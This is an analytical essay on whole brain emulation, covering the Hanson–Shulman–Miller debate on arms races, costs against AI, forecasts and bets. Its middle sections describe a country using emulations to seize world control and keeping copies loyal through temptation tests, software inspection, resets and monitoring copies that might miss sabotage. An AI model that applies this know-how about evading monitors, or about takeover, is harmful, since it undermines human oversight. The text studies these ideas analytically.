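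In the comments on Hanson's post, Shulman described how a country might go on to take control of the world. It would scan only a few skilled and loyal people, test their copies exhaustively and run them on its server farms. Some copies would operate military robots and watch the population, while others would do research at great speed. Nuclear weapons would deter other countries from attacking until the new industries were ready, and the country could then disarm everyone else.

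Hanson compared this reasoning to a "crazy paranoid rant". He argued that emulations are not inherently more winner-take-all than most technologies that displace competitors by costing less. Firms and countries would adopt emulations because they are profitable, whereas nuclear weapons are useful only for war.

The comparison with cheaper labour is fair if rivals can soon obtain similar labour, but less convincing if the leader can first increase its advantage many times over, since a very large workforce can also design weapons. Shulman also replied to Hanson's claim that self-interest restrains the powerful. He argued that a ruler usually gains from trading with other people or taxing them, but would gain little from people whose work was worth less than their food.

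Miller foresaw a prisoner's dilemma between the American and Chinese armed forces. Both would prefer to develop emulations slowly and safely, but each would do better by rushing, whatever the other did. Suppose the outcome is worth 3 to each side if both are careful and 1 to each if both rush. If only one side rushes, the outcome is worth 4 to that side and 0 to the other. Rushing then gets a side 4 instead of 3 if its rival is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival rushes. So both rush, and each gets 1 when it could have had 3.

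Hanson replied that "there need not be a 'race' to 'win'", in effect disputing Miller's payoffs. If winning alone were worth only 2.5 because the lead would be brief, and coming second were worth 2 because the loser could soon buy or copy the technology, each side would do better to be careful whatever the other did. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the size of the lead matters for peace as well as profit. Second place is tolerable when returns to research are low and leaks are frequent, but with high returns it could be disastrous, and even a government that expected peace might hesitate to risk it.

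Miller hoped that the United States would be so far ahead that China wouldn't try to win and the Americans could go slowly, though he thought this unlikely given China's rate of growth. He also reminded Hanson that the mathematician John von Neumann had advocated a first strike on the Soviet Union. The United States did not take that advice, although it was the only country with atomic bombs for four years. This gives Hanson some support, because it shows that a government can have a frightening military lead and not use it to disarm its main rival. But it is only one case, and atomic bombs could not replace the soldiers and officials needed to occupy a country.

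### Whether copies would stay loyal

A government or company that tried to dominate others with emulations would need the emulations to cooperate. Shulman developed his idea of a united workforce copied from a few loyal people in his 2010 paper. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims.

Its managers would put copies of one saved emulation through psychological tests and staged temptations, and examine the running software for signs of disloyalty. Once satisfied, they could start any number of copies from the same saved state. Experience might gradually change the copies' values, so each would work for a short time before a fresh one replaced it. Shulman thought this could supply an army, a police force and a civil service whose members all wanted the same thing.

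The members would have to accept deletion. Some people might, if they thought of it as losing a day's memories while another copy continued their life. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. A project needs only a few suitable volunteers, but it might struggle to find ones who are also excellent engineers, especially if the scan kills them.

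Hanson doubted that copies would stay united, asking, "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" He also expected companies to choose people for their earning power rather than their loyalty. Together, these points are a good reason to doubt that a commercial project would produce a superorganism by accident. They are weaker when applied to a government that chooses for loyalty from the start and replaces its copies before they can quarrel.

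Hanson's longer reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, is more persuasive. He observed that people share values closely in teams and firms but much less across nations, which suggests that agreement becomes harder to reach as groups grow. Even people with identical aims can coordinate badly. He thought that contracts, property rights and trade would provide most of the benefits that Shulman expected from shared values. An emulation could even agree, before being copied, that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

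Hanson also pointed out that frequent replacement would make the workers less innovative. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. If the managers keep only one version, that version may be worse at each job than a copy that had specialised in that job.

This objection is strongest for research, which is supposed to widen the lead. A guard who watches the same door every day can start each morning from the same saved state, but an engineer who has spent six months on a difficult fault can't pass on everything they have learned to notice by leaving notes for a successor. The project would have to let its best researchers run for years, which would give their values the most time to change. It could keep testing them or have freshly started copies watch them, though those copies might not understand the research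 well enough to recognise sabotage.

Hanson accepted that copies of one highly trained worker would find it somewhat easier to agree. Even a modest improvement in agreement could reduce leaks, because a rival can't easily hire away an employee who exists only on the leader's computers. A loyal workforce might help the leader keep its secrets for longer, even if it weren't united enough to rule a country.

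Shulman imagined one official copy for every two residents. In a country of 330 million people, at 100 chips per copy, these copies would need about 16 billion chips, or 400 times the 2026 stock. A few thousand loyal copies in senior positions would need far less hardware and might be more dangerous, because they could give orders to human soldiers and police.

He also saw a peaceful use for the same methods. Two governments that distrusted each other could set up joint inspection teams of copies loyal to each side, to check that neither was developing forbidden technology. The governments would regularly return the inspectors to their saved states, so that they forgot any military secrets they had seen, and would let them send only short public messages. Each side could then admit the other's inspectors with less fear of spying. Such a treaty could remove much of the pressure to rush in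 Miller's dilemma, but the governments would have to agree to it before either thought it was about to win.

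## What happens to the race if other AI comes first

In his 2008 account of the race, Hanson assumed that no other form of machine intelligence exists. In his later book, *The Age of Em*, he allowed for some competition, supposing that other AI would be less than halfway to human-level abilities when emulations arrived. But general AI, meaning software that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, may already be on sale by then, in which case the first emulation would have to compete with it.

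### A lower price to beat

Against human workers, an emulation is marketable when C / s < w × q, where C is its running cost per clock hour, s its speed, w the wage and q its relative productivity. Let a be the cost of having the cheapest suitable AI do what the emulation does in one subjective hour. The condition becomes

C / s < the smaller of w × q and a

An emulation that costs $150 an hour would be cheaper than a professional who charges $200, but few employers would want it if AI did the same work for $5. Human wages would still set the upper limit on an emulation's price only in jobs that no AI can do.

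Employers may take years to switch to AI, which could leave some demand for emulations in the meantime. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* cites the forecaster Patrick Molgaard's example of photographic process workers, whose numbers took five years to halve after their task became effectively obsolete. But employers who are slow to adopt AI would probably be slow to adopt emulations too.

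Falling chip prices also stop making emulations more competitive. Wages don't fall when chips get cheaper, so the owners of an emulation that costs more than human workers can wait for chip prices to drop. But AI runs on similar chips. If their price halves, the emulation and the AI both cost half as much, and the ratio between their costs stays the same. The owners can catch up only through software savings that AI doesn't share, or through chips that suit emulations better than they suit AI.

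Competing with AI is in one respect harder for an emulation than for a person, because the chips that run the emulation could run AI instead. The emulation therefore has to earn more per chip than AI would. A person who is less productive than AI can still find work at a low enough wage, because nobody can run AI on a human brain.

The risk of cheap AI lowers investors' chance of a profitable success. In the invented example of a project funded in stages, a 1% chance of success and an expected cost of $5.6 billion required a prize of $560 billion. Suppose there is also a 90% chance that AI makes the emulation's labour worthless. If investors learn whether this has happened only after paying for the human stage, they need a prize of $5.6 trillion. If they learn before that stage, and stop if the labour is worthless, their expected cost falls to $1.1 billion and the required prize to $1.1 trillion.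 The threat of AI is therefore a strong reason to delay the most expensive stage.

### Forecast dates

The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* basically agrees with the late-2040s date for a human emulation in Schons's Asimov Press essay, and expects general AI well before then. In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, Hanson gave a much later median date for human-level AI, 2150, and was fairly sure it would not come within thirty years. He gave that forecast when GPT-3 and DALL-E were the AI demonstrations in the news, and progress since then makes such a late date harder to defend.

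| Forecast | Date | What it refers to | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons, small brain | 2029–2034 | accurate model of a brain such as a fly's | about $100 million |
| Schons, mouse | 2030s, or ten years later | first convincing mouse emulation | about $1 billion, or ten times that |
| Schons, human | late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | first human emulation, generic | tens of billions |
| Forum post, general AI | probably by 2031–2036, otherwise by 2046 | AGI, not precisely defined | AI spending stays in the hundreds of billions |
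| Hanson, human-level AI | about 2150 | matches most people in every intellectual domain | none specified |

Hanson's date covers emulations as well as other AI, and he thought emulation only "a bit more likely" than language models to come first. He was therefore more pessimistic about emulation than Schons is. Schons's date is also for a generic brain, not a copy of a particular worker.

Nobody has committed the money that Schons's dates require. The forum post puts spending on emulation itself in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. At $30 million a year, the field would need more than thirty years to spend the billion that Schons allows for a mouse. The post's author says the late 2040s date depends on current investment, but at that level even the 2030s mouse looks unlikely. The author concedes that spending on the scale of AI would bring emulation sooner.

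Cheaper mapping alone would not close the gap. MxSchons' *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the survey Schons led, shows mapping costs falling towards $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, mapping a mouse brain would cost about $70 million, but mapping a human brain would still cost $86 billion.

Emulation would come first only if general AI took more than twenty years or emulation arrived before a date that Schons already calls optimistic. Neither is impossible, but an investor deciding in 2026 has good reason to expect general AI to exist before the product does.

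### Whether an emulation could compete

The forum post's author argues that an emulation would cost between a hundred and a million times as much as AI, depending on the comparison.

The largest figure comes from comparing the cost of writing a 2,000-word memo. An AI model would produce about 3,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that developers charge for. At $10 to $30 per million tokens, the memo would cost 3 to 9 cents. An emulation that took four hours at $40,000 an hour would cost $160,000, about two to five million times as much.

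This comparison includes only the cost of typing for the AI, but a professional's memo may also require reading documents, trying several arguments and checking facts. Suppose the AI uses a thousand times as many tokens and a person is paid $100 to spend half an hour checking the result. The memo then costs $130 to $190, and the emulation is still roughly a thousand times more expensive. But at this stage an ordinary human writer, who would charge $800, would also be cheaper than the emulation. Competition from AI matters more later, when the emulation costs only $200 an hour. Its memo would then cost as much as the human's, but still four to six times as much as the AI's.

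The hardware for an emulation could also run other AI. The 20,000 chips in the forum post's central estimate could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each, or 200 copies if future models need 100 chips each. Compared with 1,250 copies, an emulation running at twice human speed would be the better use of the chips only if each copy did less than 1/625 of a person's work.

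The count of copies is hard to interpret because one copy of a model isn't equivalent to one worker. A copy can usually serve many users at once, so the figures may understate AI's advantage. But even a thousand copies don't help with a job that none of them can do. The present gap of a thousandfold or more is also a poor guide to how a mature emulation would compare. If engineers could run an emulation on 100 chips, it would use no more hardware than one copy of a large future model.

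The author has a more general reason to expect AI to stay ahead. The brain evolved under tight physical limits, and much of it does things that desk work doesn't need. A faithful emulation inherits that design, but AI doesn't have to. This argument seems right for work where only the result matters, but it is weaker if customers want something that only a human mind provides.

The author thinks advanced AI would need at least six months, and more realistically over a year, to produce a human emulation. Researchers would have to work out how synapses change, check the results on a mouse and only then scan a person. Each step would take some minimum amount of time, however much thinking went into it.

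A year looks like a minimum. Factories make a few hundred suitable research microscopes a year, and scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 of them. Scanning it in two months, as the six-month schedule would probably require, would take about 96,000. AI might design new factories quickly, but somebody would still have to build them and obtain the lenses, lasers and cameras.

The exact delay may not matter much for the labour market, because an AI that can do all the research needed for emulation can presumably do most of the work an emulated professional would sell. The forum post's conclusion depends more on its assumption that emulation needs general AI. If specialised programs could trace neurons and fit the models while AI remained poor at other jobs, an emulation could still enter a market where human wages set the price of labour.

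### How AI could speed up emulation

AI helps most with tracing neurons. In the mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting the tracing of each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work by 150 million people. No emulation project could employ that many people, so a human connectome is practical only if software does nearly all the checking.

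AI can also help find the update rules. According to the forum post, a million laboratory measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million measurements would cost $5–10 billion. If an AI chose the most informative experiments, a million measurements might be enough. Each measurement would still cost about the same, because the laboratory work would not change.

AI could help more with simulated measurements. In one recent simulation, a large computer node took ten days to compute ten seconds of chemistry in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron where a synapse sits. Better algorithms could reduce both the computing time and the number of simulations needed. If they cut the computing time a thousandfold or more, projects could replace much of the laboratory work with simulations.

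The time needed to grow and prepare tissue limits how much other AI could speed up this work. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature, and each cubic-millimetre block of brain takes four or five days to prepare and image. A project can buy more equipment to process more blocks at once, but it can't speed up the chemistry in each block.

Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply through a process of dozens of interdependent steps. Laboratory skills take years to learn, and ethical rules limit work on human tissue. MxSchons' *Press & Media* lists experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the field's bottleneck. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, reports extraordinary progress in imaging preserved brains but continuing difficulty in recording from living ones. AI can extract more from each recording but can't recover signals the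 recording missed.

Even a partial speed-up could change whether emulation or general AI arrives first. If half of the 22 years from 2026 to 2048 were analysis that AI could finish almost immediately, emulation would arrive around 2037, close to the forum post's forecast for general AI. This is optimistic, because it assumes that very good research AI is available now.

If every project can rent the same AI, good tracing and modelling will no longer put one project ahead. The project with the most microscopes, the best-prepared tissue and the most useful recordings will lead.

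Investors might also prefer to wait for better AI. The forum post roughly estimates that if general AI is ten years away, the whole field would spend about $600 million before then and shorten the later race by two months. An investor who spends $100 million now would account for about 15% of that saving, which is a lead of nine days.

The estimate is probably too low for money spent on tissue work. Its author assumes that advanced AI will supersede most earlier results and that early research can't do much of the work on update rules, but also says that physical experiments will be the slow part once AI is available. AI couldn't quickly replace a large collection of measurements made beforehand, so having one might save several months. Early investors would do better to pay for such data than for software.

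### Hanson's defence of emulation first

In his book, Hanson gave his emulation scenario at least a 5% chance of being a useful guide to the future. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen* (2019), he raised this to 80% and offered to bet at even odds.

Hanson argued from the history of technology that an old technology lasts longer when people use it in many different settings and when both it and its rival come in many varieties. Asphalt took over nearly all road traffic, but people still walk and wear wool long after the invention of cars and synthetic cloth. Mental work is extremely varied, so he expected AI to displace people gradually, task by task.

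He thought AI's main advantage over people was that computer hardware keeps improving while brains don't. Emulations would remove that advantage by running on the same hardware, and might then take back tasks that people had recently lost to AI. He also thought the brain's software was unusually well integrated, and that matching it at what it does best would require unrealistically large investments in other software. He argued that his scenario would still be useful even if emulations earned only 10% of world income.

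Hanson's argument is weakest in its claim about hardware. Emulations and AI models would have access to the same chips, but present estimates suggest an emulation needs more than a thousand times as many as a copy of a leading AI model. His argument works only after engineers have removed most of that difference, and the leading emulation project may run out of money before then.

He also called it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to invent general AI through a few key insights. Events so far partly support him. No AI company has left the others far behind, and Epoch AI estimates a four-month gap between private and downloadable models, which suggests that progress spreads quickly. But a single language model can now write software, summarise contracts and draft memos. Such broad ability arrived in one kind of system much sooner than his picture of many separate tools would suggest.

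Two bets test his view. The first, against Joshua Fox, asks which kind of general machine intelligence will dominate. Hanson published these terms:

- The bet comes due when machine intelligence at or above the human level first controls more computing power than ordinary humans do. Human brains count as computing power.
- Hanson wins if emulation-based systems control more of the machines' share than other AI does. Otherwise Fox wins.
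- The odds are even, and the loser pays whatever $3,000 invested in S&P 500-like funds on the day of the bet is then worth.
- In doubtful cases, the judge asks whether the winning system is closer to an emulation of one brain's cell connections or to the general algorithms in AI journals.
- The bet is void if its terms no longer make much sense.

Hanson would not win this bet with one very expensive emulation. He reasoned that people rarely redesign something as intricate as a city, a language or a legal code from scratch, because adapting the existing one is easier. The human mind is at least as intricate, and the economy has developed around it, so he expected the winning machines to copy its details wholesale.

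Language models weaken this argument because they offer another way to inherit human detail. They learn much of what people know from an enormous amount of human writing, without anyone scanning a brain. They would still count against Hanson, since they are closer to the algorithms in AI journals than to brain emulations.

In the second bet, Robin Hanson wagered against Matthew Barnett that "ems will come before de novo AGI", meaning general AI that is not copied from a brain. Barnett posted the question on the forecasting site Metaculus as *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, and in autumn 2024 its 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3% chance. Their estimate fits the dates above, though they are volunteers and not an authority on neuroscience.

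Even if emulation came first, other AI might follow too soon for anyone to build a business. Hanson addresses this concern in *Researcher Returns Diminish*. He estimates that ordinary AI would take about three centuries at past rates of progress, or twenty doublings of the world economy. If emulations arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain. An emulation economy that doubled every month would complete those in ten months, but its workers would run so fast that they would experience at least ten centuries.

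He added that progress grows roughly as the square root of the number of researchers. These diminishing returns would stop emulated AI researchers from ending the era within hours, but his result depends mostly on the three-century estimate. If AI were only fifteen years from human level at the old pace, one doubling would remain and the emulation era would last a month. A project's investors would care about that calendar month, even if it felt much longer to their emulated workers.

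### If AI stalls or governments restrict it

A long pause in AI progress would restore much of Hanson's race, depending on the cause. If AI researchers ran out of ideas while chips kept getting cheaper, emulations would gain on AI and could sell work that AI still did badly. If chips or electricity became scarce, emulations would be held back at least as much as AI, because they need so much hardware.

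Governments could also forbid AI beyond some level of ability. AI already in use would remain, so emulations would have to find work that requires more ability than the law allows AI to have, or jobs reserved for people. The same law might restrict the AI tools that trace neurons, or emulations themselves. Regulators who feared machines that could copy themselves and work faster than people would have reason to include emulations.

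The forum post's author considers a different purpose, in which governments stop AI development and use emulations of trusted people to manage the risks before it resumes. The author puts the chance of a world in which emulations would be useful and countries agree to such a pause at about 1%. Its value to a project also depends on how long the agreement lasts. If it has a constant chance h of collapsing each month and emulation takes T months, finishing Δ months sooner makes the difference with a probability of about

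h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This probability is largest when h = 1/T. If T is twelve months and $100 million saves the 0.3 months it is supposed to, the probability is about 0.9%. The extra spending wouldn't help if the agreement collapsed before the emulation was ready, or if it lasted long enough to leave plenty of time anyway. The probability would be higher if early tissue data saved more time, but a government would still be betting mainly on how long the agreement lasts.

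### Customers who don't want cheap labour

Scientists may want an emulation for the same features that make it an inefficient worker. According to the survey's executive summary, reprinted in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*, accurate emulations combine the control of a computer model with the biological detail needed to study thought and disease. A researcher could silence one type of cell, repeat the experiment from the same starting state and record every neuron, which is impossible in a living brain.

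For these customers, an emulation has to cost less than the experiments it replaces or improves. Schons estimates that a mouse brain made of the simplest model neurons would run on about 20 chips, or $40 an hour at current rents, which a laboratory could afford immediately. A more detailed mouse brain would cost more, but it would not have to be cheaper than a human worker.

The first two stages of the invented project, a fly and then a mouse, have an expected cost of $0.6 billion and a 10% chance of success, so they would break even if success earned $6 billion. Drug companies might pay that much if they could reliably use a mouse emulation to decide which compounds to drop. A hundred companies paying $20 million a year would spend $6 billion in three years. But AI trained on laboratory data might make useful predictions for less, so the emulation's developers would have to show that modelling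 the brain's actual workings gave better answers.

Medical use of a human emulation could justify a high running cost. If a test had a 10% chance of preventing a failed $50 million drug trial, a company could pay up to $5 million for it, enough to run the emulation for 125 hours at $40,000 an hour. The emulation would need more molecular detail than one built for office work, because drugs act on particular receptors, and engineers could not remove that detail to cut costs. It might also be conscious, so a regulator could reasonably treat the test as an experiment on a person.

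Much of Hanson's sequence still applies in this market. Projects still raise money, most may still fail, and the winners still have to show that their emulation works. But a generic brain is good enough for many experiments, so projects don't need to choose a brilliant volunteer, and success doesn't produce millions of workers who speed up the economy. A rival that arrives a year later could sell a different species or a model of a different disease. The prize is probably billions of dollars rather than trillions. That could attract drug companies and specialist investors to the animal stages, but governments or charities would have to pay for most of the human stage.

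People who want to continue their own lives are a different market. For them, AI is a poor substitute for emulation because it doesn't preserve their memories. They would accept a slow and unproductive emulation but not a generic one. The project would have to capture the individual and get the update rules right, so the first working emulation would be harder to make than one built for science.

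The cost of the scan would also fall on one customer instead of being shared among thousands of copies. If later scans cost $1 billion each, as the forum post's estimates suggest, only a few people could pay. At $40,000 an hour, running the emulation continuously would cost another $350 million a year. Running it one day in ten and storing it in between would reduce that to $35 million. An endowment of about $1.2 billion earning 3% a year after inflation could cover this.

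Billionaires might fund the research in the hope of surviving death, and they would have less need to win a race. A company planning to sell emulations' labour fails if AI takes its customers before it has a product. Someone who wants to survive can have their brain preserved and leave money for a scan decades later, if preservation keeps enough of the brain's structure. They would gain more from a reliable method than from an early one, and could use a rival's method.
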